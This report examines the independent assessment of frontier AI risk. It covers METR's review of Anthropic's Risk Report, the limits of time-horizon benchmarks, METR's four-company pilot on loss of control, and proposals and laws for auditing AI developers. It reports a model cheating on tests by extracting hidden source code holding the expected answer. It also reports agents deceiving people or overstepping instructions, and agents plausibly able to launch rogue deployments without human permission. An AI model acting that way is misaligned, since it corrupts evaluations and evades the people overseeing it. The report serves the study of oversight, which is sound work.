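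Most of the evidence that persuaded METR came from outside the Risk Report. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by then the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a risky field of science. METR found other material that Anthropic had supplied privately, such as examples of the model's mistakes, helpful but not sufficient.

Months of public use can be very strong evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that a model can automate some field of research, and thinks that if it can, there is an 80% chance that somebody will notice and say so within three months. After three months of silence, the chance is

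(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

A survey of 16 people could not have changed a sceptic's mind that much. But the evidence exists only because Anthropic had already released the model, and if the estimate had been wrong, the public would have found out from the consequences.

METR indicates that before the launch, without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and rated some of the issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A reviewer in January could probably have said that full automation looked unlikely, given the weaknesses the staff described, and that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low. Even January was late for this danger, because Anthropic uses its models internally before it sells them. A model that accelerates AI research would do so inside the company first, where a lack of public reports is much less informative.

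METR recommended that later reports use larger, more neutrally worded surveys and track indicators that might give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on inputs to AI research. Anthropic's August report included a benchmark of already solved technical problems, which at least produced a number that people could dispute.

### The terms of the review

On 6 March 2026, about a month after the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a private supplement to the Risk Report. The supplement included the survey questions and an internal review of the report. Anthropic and METR talked in a shared Slack channel. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

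On 27 April METR sent two finished versions of its review. The first reviewed the Risk Report as it stood. The second left out one significant issue and one minor one because METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest". METR advises people to read the first, which is sensible because the second gives Anthropic credit for changes it had not yet made.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review, and METR could have disclosed that it had done so, but Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic could also veto publication. METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it never appeared. METR wanted to eliminate the veto in future, but Anthropic still had one over the first of the autumn reviews.

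By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR noted that the review's findings did not apply to that model.

### The 16-hour limit

METR's tests were part of the evidence that had rescued Anthropic's conclusion, and they were also reaching their limits. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best known of them, which measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A 12-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours, not that the model works for 12 hours.

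Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR says not to take the number literally, because the set contains few very long tasks and METR has often had to guess how long those take people. The result was still useful for judging Opus 4.6, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and a model that fails half of the 12-hour ones is some way from doing a researcher's whole job.

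Mythos Preview was harder to measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. With so few long tasks, one broken task or lucky run can change the estimate a lot. On 8 May METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

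The problem got worse in June, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, excluding them gave 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

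METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. With Opus 4.6, METR had used its own measurements to make up for the developer's weak evidence, but this time its own evidence was weak, so it relied partly on OpenAI's.

### What has replaced the old measurements

METR published a new set of tests in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The tests include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This length is reportedly doubling every 3.6 months, and at that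 rate it would grow to ten working weeks in a year. METR can hardly pay several experts to spend ten weeks on each task, so it will have to rely more and more on estimates of how long a task would take.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's staff had complained in February that Opus 4.6 lacked taste, and these tasks come closer to testing that than any coding problem does. Grading the evaluation designs again relies on the opinions of a small group of staff, but METR doesn't sell the models it grades.

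The other replacement was to measure the pace of progress from inside the company. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores.

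METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That figure is as much a matter of opinion as anything in the February survey, but METR labelled it a guess. The other figures are much closer to a best estimate with stated uncertainty than Anthropic's bare "very low" is.

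However, readers can check less of this review than of the spring one, from which Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for evidence about how to speed up AI research.

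METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two, a threshold in Anthropic's policy, but did not disclose that Anthropic thought it might be over the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writing in a personal capacity and without access to the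 redacted material, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

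## A four-company pilot and the limits on outside assessors

Besides reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026 and published conclusions that none of the four could veto. It also listed the concessions it had made to the companies, which is unusual and lets readers judge how much those concessions could have biased what the public learned.

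### What the companies provided

In autumn 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced plans for the first comprehensive assessment of the near-term risk that the industry loses control of its AI systems. The first result, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), appeared on 19 May. It covers the companies' internal use of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, over the four weeks from 16 February.

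Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also supplied private information about what the model could do, how staff used and oversaw AI, and how fast it was improving. METR produced some evidence itself. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists four METR benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also collected incidents in which agents had deceived people or overstepped their instructions, including some the companies had reported privately.

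METR then wrote a private report for each company. METR also wrote the public report, and the companies decided which of their private information it could include. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as notice only, and made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish.

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust.

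The usual practice is to assess one model when it goes on sale. METR considers periodic assessments of whole companies much more promising for risks from misaligned models. These assessments can cover models that never go on sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which launch reviews would have missed.

### What the public might not learn

METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave without any public announcement until it approved the release of its private information. It could therefore withdraw unannounced if it disliked its private report, but no longer had that option by the time it saw the public draft.

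Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the ones that stay will look better than the industry as a whole. Suppose an assessor examines 100 developers and finds serious problems at 30 of them. If 15 of those 30 leave, the published report covers the remaining 85 developers, 15 of which have serious problems. Readers would see a rate of about 18% instead of 30%, although every published statement is true. Even if no company leaves, the option to leave can influence the assessment, because an assessor that might lose one of its four companies has a reason to word its private findings gently.

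The companies could also remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR marked a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective call. A number of interesting supporting details were therefore removed without a mark. METR had seen these details and could take them into account, but readers had less evidence to check its reasoning. METR also set itself a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions.

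Anonymity protects the worst company at the expense of the others. If readers learn that one of four companies has a weak safeguard, but not which one, they can only give each a 25% chance of being that company. The three careful companies share the suspicion and get no credit for being careful.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful publisher might drop a claim that is both shaky and beside the point. The risk of bias comes from applying this standard more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, and small omissions can add up. Suppose an assessor has five independent suspicions about a company, each 60% likely to be right. None is solid enough to print, but the chance that at least one is right is

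1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

A reader who sees none of the five will think better of the company than the assessor does.

METR explained that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the pilot's design and smaller decisions. A reader commented under METR's announcement that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR needs the companies for access to unreleased models, which no donor can provide, more than for money. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does accept a significant amount of free model usage. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Companies can choose among evaluators. Anthropic, for example, also works with SecureBio and Accenture and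 is talking to several other organisations.

### Why METR stands by its conclusions

METR stands by its claims and conclusions despite these limits. That is reasonable, because the concessions affected what it left out but did not let any company dictate a conclusion. METR also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

However, the two parts of the main conclusion don't deserve equal confidence. All the concessions favoured the companies, so they can't explain why METR said that agents could plausibly start rogue deployments. The concessions could more easily have affected the reassuring finding that such deployments would not have been highly robust. If a company withheld a serious incident, METR might have underestimated what the agents could do.

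METR has its own interest in how the pilot looks. Its June update for supporters called the report "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date" and did not repeat the limits METR had disclosed in May. The description may well be accurate, since there were few comparable assessments. But a donor who read only the update would not have known that companies could leave the pilot without a public announcement.

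METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It expected agents to be able to run substantially more robust rogue deployments within months, so its reassurance from the spring is a poor guide to December's models.

METR does not appear to have published a second report. On 5 December, its home page featured newer work on individual companies and on a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but no new four-company assessment. The list of METR's updates up to 5 November doesn't include one either, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the first report. The first report came out nine weeks after the period it covered, so if METR examined the companies in October or November, its findings might not be ready yet.

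Some of METR's terms have since improved with at least one company. Its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but they know roughly where the gaps are, whereas they could not tell where details had been removed from the spring report.

### Producing facts and analysing evidence

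Part of the difficulty is that people expect one assessor to do several jobs. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, has drawn some distinctions between these jobs, and he thinks the one that comes up most is between producing facts and analysing evidence.

Outside assessors can produce facts, for example by measuring how many hacking tasks a model can solve, or analyse evidence, for example by reading a developer's case for safety and judging whether the conclusion follows. The engineers who repeated the pollution measurements in Gujarat produced facts, while METR (2026) mostly analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey. The Frontier Risk Report combined both kinds of work.

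Shlegeris doubts that one organisation needs to do both, because the skills seem very different. For example, specialists who test a company's security by trying to break in would gain little from working for the group that judges the company's overall risk. He expects that when AI is most dangerous, outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. He finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing so often treat the two jobs as one.

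Bias enters the two jobs at different points. A team that produces facts can get a low score through weak elicitation, but a second team can repeat the test and discover the error. An analyst depends on what the company hands over. Suppose a company has recorded 20 incidents in which its agents disobeyed instructions, but passes on only the 12 mildest. The analyst can reason flawlessly and still reach the wrong answer, and a reader will find no mistake in the analysis.

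For that reason, it can help if the analyst also runs tests, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.6. An organisation that only analysed evidence would have had to rely on someone else's tests.

An analyst also has to decide how much of the evidence to pass on. Shlegeris uses "evidence-laundering", which he doesn't mean as an insult, for assessments whose conclusions rely on facts they don't state. For example, an assessor might read private material and tell the public only whether things look fine. He thinks the Frontier Risk Report did this only slightly, by not identifying which company some of the facts concerned. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied much more heavily on unstated facts because of the company's redactions.

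In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that assessors should rely on unstated facts as little as possible. She accepts that readers must trust assessors not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't have to trust assessors' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If assessors publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can form their own view and see which assessors are competent and which are too friendly. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity, but her proposal would expose METR's mistakes as well as those of others, which counts in its favour.

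The November assessment, published six weeks after her essay, shows how hard this is. An assessor with deeper access sees better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be secret. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give assessors deep access and let them report reasoned conclusions. The public then has to rely on the assessor's judgement of material that no other outsider can check.

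An organisation that works mainly from public evidence avoids this problem and can also risk offending people. When a commenter compared assessors with the accountants who stayed quiet about Enron to keep a large client, Shlegeris replied that Redwood was mostly not in that position. Losing its official relationships with developers would be unpleasant but would not threaten its existence. However, an organisation this independent may not see the evidence that matters most.

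### How to score a company that stays silent

Assessors also need a rule for companies that don't provide enough evidence. Shlegeris asks whether an assessor should give such a company a bad score or make its best guess. Developers face the same choice between a conservative bound and a best estimate when they report on their own models.

In a hypothetical example, three developers have true risk scores of 2, 5 and 8, where 10 is the most dangerous. Developers that disclose their evidence get their true scores, and the others get a default score. Each developer wants the lowest score possible.

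| True score | Effect of disclosing if silence scores 5 | Effect of disclosing if silence scores 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points better | 8 points better |
| 5 | No change | 5 points better |
| 8 | 3 points worse | 2 points better |

A default of 5 is the average of the three, so it is the natural best estimate for a developer the assessor knows nothing about. But with that default, only the safest developer gains by disclosing, and the riskiest does better by hiding. With a default of 10, all three gain by disclosing.

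Even then, the incentive is weakest for the riskiest developer, which gains only 2 points. If disclosure also has drawbacks, such as lawyers' time or the danger of a leak, and the developer considers them as bad as losing 3 points, it will still stay silent, while the other two will disclose.

A good best estimate would rise from 5 as developers disclosed their scores. Suppose the assessor knows the three scores but not which developer has which. Once the safest developer discloses, the other two must have scores of 5 and 8, so the default should rise to their average, 6.5. The middle developer then gains by disclosing too, and the assessor can infer that the remaining developer's score is 8. If every developer is free to disclose, an assessor who takes account of who stays silent ends up exposing the riskiest one without ever assuming the worst.

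This reasoning fails if a developer has a good reason for silence. Suppose the safest developer can't disclose its evidence because describing its defences would help thieves get past them, and the riskiest stays silent too. Their average score is 5, and it remains 5 if the middle developer also stays silent. The riskiest developer can therefore pass as average indefinitely. The assessor's estimate is right on average but wrong by 3 points about each of the two, too high for one and too low for the other.

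With a default of 10, the riskiest developer comes forward, but the safest gets a score that is 8 points too high. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how people use the scores. A regulator deciding whom to inspect would probably accept it, because a needless inspection does little harm compared with overlooking the most dangerous company. But a customer looking for the safest developer would pick the wrong one.

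Something similar happened to AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, which at first gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little about its security. Shlegeris reports that some people at Google DeepMind said the rating made the site less credible or less useful to them. They had an obvious interest in a better rating, but they may also have known things about Google's security that the public didn't.

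Both sides could have been right if Google had excellent security but published very little evidence of it. A low rating would then be defensible as a conservative bound but wrong as a best estimate, and a reader who saw only the number would probably take it for a best estimate. Shlegeris warns that developers can easily discredit worst-case ratings, particularly with their own employees and others who have private information. Losing credibility with employees is a serious problem for an assessor, since they are among the few people who can press a company to disclose more. Shlegeris still thinks assessors should plausibly try worst-case ratings, though he expects it might be hard to win support for them.

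An assessor could publish two clearly labeled scores, the lowest that the disclosed evidence allows and the one it considers most likely. Readers would then no longer mistake missing evidence for a sign of poor security. But companies would still have an incentive to disclose only if something depended on the lowest score, such as an inspection or a government contract. If everyone quoted the most likely score instead, companies could again withhold evidence with little consequence.

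Confidential access weakens the security argument for silence, because a developer can show its defences to an assessor without revealing them to thieves. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most restricted material. Some risk remains, because an assessor that holds the secrets of four rival companies is an attractive target. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

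Scores also make companies easy to compare, which METR tried to avoid in the pilot. According to Shlegeris, comparisons push companies to behave better but also give them more to lose by sharing private information. METR was asking four competitors to share secrets voluntarily, so it had good reason to put getting that information ahead of pressuring them.

Letting companies leave silently is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement, because a rule for scoring silence can't work if the public doesn't know which companies were silent. A company that left the pilot would have received neither a 5 nor a 10. METR could name the companies it has invited before the next assessment starts. Some might then refuse to take part, but people could at least ask them why.

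## Proposals for permanent independent review

METR's pilot depended on the goodwill of four companies, any of which could have dropped out without saying so publicly. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed arrangements that would be harder to leave. The proposals differ on who chooses the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see, whether anyone reruns the tests, who publishes the result, and what happens after a bad finding. Most were still proposals as of 5 December 2026.

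### What an audit would cover

The most detailed design is in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI. In an audit, as the paper defines it, outsiders verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

An auditor can verify a claim, such as a company's report of how much computing power it used in training, by confirming that it is true, or evaluate something by measuring or analysing it. A rule-out needs both, because a developer can report its test score truthfully and still have put too little effort into elicitation.

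The paper's proposal applies to developers whose best models are no more than a year behind the state of the art, and mainly to those that don't release their models for public download. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how it makes safety decisions. They would choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking only the ones the company selected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

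Each finding would include the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions no longer apply. A change to a model or the software around it can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so the paper proposes automated monitoring between the deeper reviews.

The auditors could publish a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board and executives, and sometimes a regulator, would see the full version. The paper leaves the consequences of a bad audit mostly to others. It expresses hope that customers, insurers and investors will favour companies that pass, and it calls on governments to accredit auditors and punish negligent ones.

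Several contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, that would probably get more work if audits became routine. They therefore also have an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the case for audits wrong.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends two weeks with a model can't provide as much assurance as one who has worked inside the company for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusion still depends on the company's unverified claims.

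| Level | What the auditor does | What readers must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time | Much of what the company says about the system |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and assesses risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, across all the relevant systems and processes | That the company has not deceived the auditor in some important way |
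| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that withstand deception | Very little that matters |

The paper recommends AAL-1 now for frontier AI in general and describes it as the peak of current practice. It proposes AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as technically and organisationally infeasible for now, and calls for research to make them feasible.

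In the invented example from earlier, a developer's model solved 35 of 100 hacking tasks. An AAL-1 auditor could rerun the tasks but would largely have to trust the developer about which model it was testing and what tools the staff had tried. At AAL-2, the auditor could also read the test logs, interview the staff and ask whether the developer was using a stronger model internally. At AAL-3, the auditor would check for itself that the logs were complete. Only an AAL-4 auditor could be confident that the developer hadn't secretly swapped in a weaker model for the test.

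No audit available today can rule out deliberate deception. This may matter less for capability estimates, because a developer can bias an estimate without deceiving anyone, by investigating only the scores it finds inconvenient. An auditor with the logs could see that pattern, so AAL-2 would catch much of this bias. METR's eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic in the autumn seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although Anthropic decided whether to allow it and redacted most of the best evidence.

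### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry, in either direction. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

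Shopping around for an auditor is a problem even if every auditor is honest and competent. Suppose five auditors would put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from the same model at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in 10,000. If a regulator assigns one at random, the expected estimate is 3 in 10,000. A developer that has read their earlier reports can pick the one who will give the lowest estimate. Licensing alone would not prevent this, because all five could hold the same licence.

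Unlike standard terms, random assignment would take the choice of reviewer away from the developer. A regulator could follow Gujarat's reform by assigning reviewers at random and paying them from a levy on AI developers. The shortage of qualified reviewers makes this difficult, because a random draw from a pool of two offers little protection and the reviewer drawn may lack the right expertise. But the developer would at least lose its veto over who examines it. Anthropic's policy is a halfway arrangement, in which the company chooses the reviewer of a Risk Report and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice.

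### What the evaluator can see

Independent evaluators may still underestimate a model if they can do little more than type in questions. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time. It combines the first two into three access levels.

At AL1, the evaluator sends questions to the model and reads its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, and learns little else about it. Charnock and colleagues think this level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. At AL2, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information about its training, safeguards and the like. This level might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one. At AL3, the evaluator has full access to the internals,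 can train the model further, and gets comprehensive information. This level might suit a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluator's result.

Deeper access can change a capability estimate considerably. One thing an AL2 evaluator may see is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question 1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the correct one even once:

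1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.95.

An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read off the 1% after a single question. The advantage is smaller for long answers because a model can word a correct one in many ways. At AL3, an evaluator could also train the model on the dangerous task, which may reveal abilities that no prompt brings out.

Time is often the scarcest of the three. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Charnock and colleagues describe pre-release access ranging from none to more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the specific model and rerun those that break, which reduces both overestimates and underestimates.

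The levels describe what an evaluator can see but not how independent it is. A developer could give AL3 access to a reviewer that it picked, pays and can silence. An audit would need both a high level of access and good terms of engagement, and a reader should ask about each separately.

### Audit cards and the industry's narrower view

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked at published AI evaluations and found that most left out crucial context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access. It proposes that every evaluation come with an audit card describing who the auditors are, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and how others could review the result.

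METR did much of this voluntarily when it listed its concessions to the four companies. A standard card would make such a list routine and its absence noticeable. But a card only discloses a conflict of interest. A reader who learns that the developer paid the auditor still has to guess how much that changed the estimate. This is probably hard to guess, since the bias in the German bank data was much larger for some borrowers than for others.

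The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessment more narrowly, as a supplement to a company's own tests. It considers such assessment useful mainly when outsiders have expertise the company lacks or when a second opinion could confirm an uncertain result. The developer would decide when either condition applies.

If developers requested review only when they were uncertain, scarce reviewers would go to the tests where they can help most. But a developer that has stopped testing early after a convenient score doesn't feel uncertain and would see no reason to ask for a review, so the reviews would miss the estimates in which the developer is wrongly confident.

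### What existing law requires

The European Union has the most extensive written provisions for independent review. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and developers can choose to meet them by signing the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories to the Code's Safety & Security Chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for serious risks, in addition to running their own tests.

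The Code excuses a signatory from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, which the signatory can argue partly by showing that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher. The second is when the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified, although it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

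The second exception is a sensible way to handle missing evidence. The first is more worrying because it depends on the developer's own measurements. A developer that fails to elicit a new model's full capabilities may conclude that the model is no more dangerous than the old one, and so avoid the outside test that would have exposed the mistake.

The Code also provides for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without defining the term. It could mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but their reading doesn't bind the EU's AI Office. On that reading, a developer could offer only the lowest level and still call its access appropriate.

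In the United States, the main laws so far come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law allows them to report that none were.

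SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. In principle, this covers a company that claims to have ruled out a dangerous capability when it knows the claim is unsound. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is fair, since developers would otherwise publish as little as they could, but it also protects most of the motivated judgement that makes best estimates hard to trust. For example, if a developer gave its model only one attempt at each task, a prosecutor would have to show that stopping there was unreasonable, which would be difficult because the field has no agreed number of attempts.

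New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law and also relies on disclosure. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Auditors by 31 December

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up strong internal controls and to have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of each company's board would receive the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text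 allows that the steps might later become law.

The accord had no deadlines until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

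Oddly, the companies will choose their auditors a month before they have to have the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. Since the standards are internal, a company could also pass the audit by carefully following weak ones. An audit of this kind might well have found the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, which was a control failure. It would be less likely to find that a capability score was too low, unless the auditor's contract covers the tests themselves.

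### Three bills before Congress

No federal law requires permanent independent review. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

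The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license. The July version, which Trahan has since revised, is strictest for the largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain a verifier permanently. Probably about five companies are that large. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the company reduces catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

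The Commerce Department would set standards for the verifiers' skills and independence, but each developer would hire a licensed verifier "of its choice", according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill. The July version addresses the resulting conflict of interest mainly through monitoring, by having Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are from the industry.

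A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Large developers would also need a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with their own safety frameworks, and would have to publish a redacted version.

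Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, also uses independent verifiers but requires government approval before a company can release an advanced model. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that the law should require them everywhere.

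The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards before any internal or external use. When the sponsors released an outline in November, one of them, Celeste Maloy, said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

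| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who assesses the model | What a bad finding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for companies that sign it | The developer, plus outsiders it appoints, with exceptions | The developer must weigh it when deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer, which discloses any outside help | Nothing automatic, but misleading statements can bring fines |
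| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, in force from January 2027 | The developer | Nothing automatic |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The developer, with a hired auditor to check its controls | A report to a committee of the board |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | A licensed verifier that the developer chooses | Referral to the government, which can suspend the model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | An independent verifier | The government can withhold approval |
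| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The government can block release |

The bills would treat an uncertain result very differently. Claude Opus 4 was in what Karnofsky calls a grey zone. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government act only on something like a best estimate that disaster is close, so a verifier would have had no imminent risk to refer and the release would have gone ahead. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, the developer needs approval before any release, so the same uncertainty could hold the model back. How often that happened would depend on how much evidence the regulator demanded.

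Licensing gives a developer a strong reason to produce convincing evidence and an equally strong reason to produce a low score, which makes it more important for someone else to rerun the tests. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would put less pressure on the developer's estimate, because few honest estimates would come close to triggering it. For the same reason, it would seldom affect a model in the grey zone.

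### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators stationed inside the leading laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

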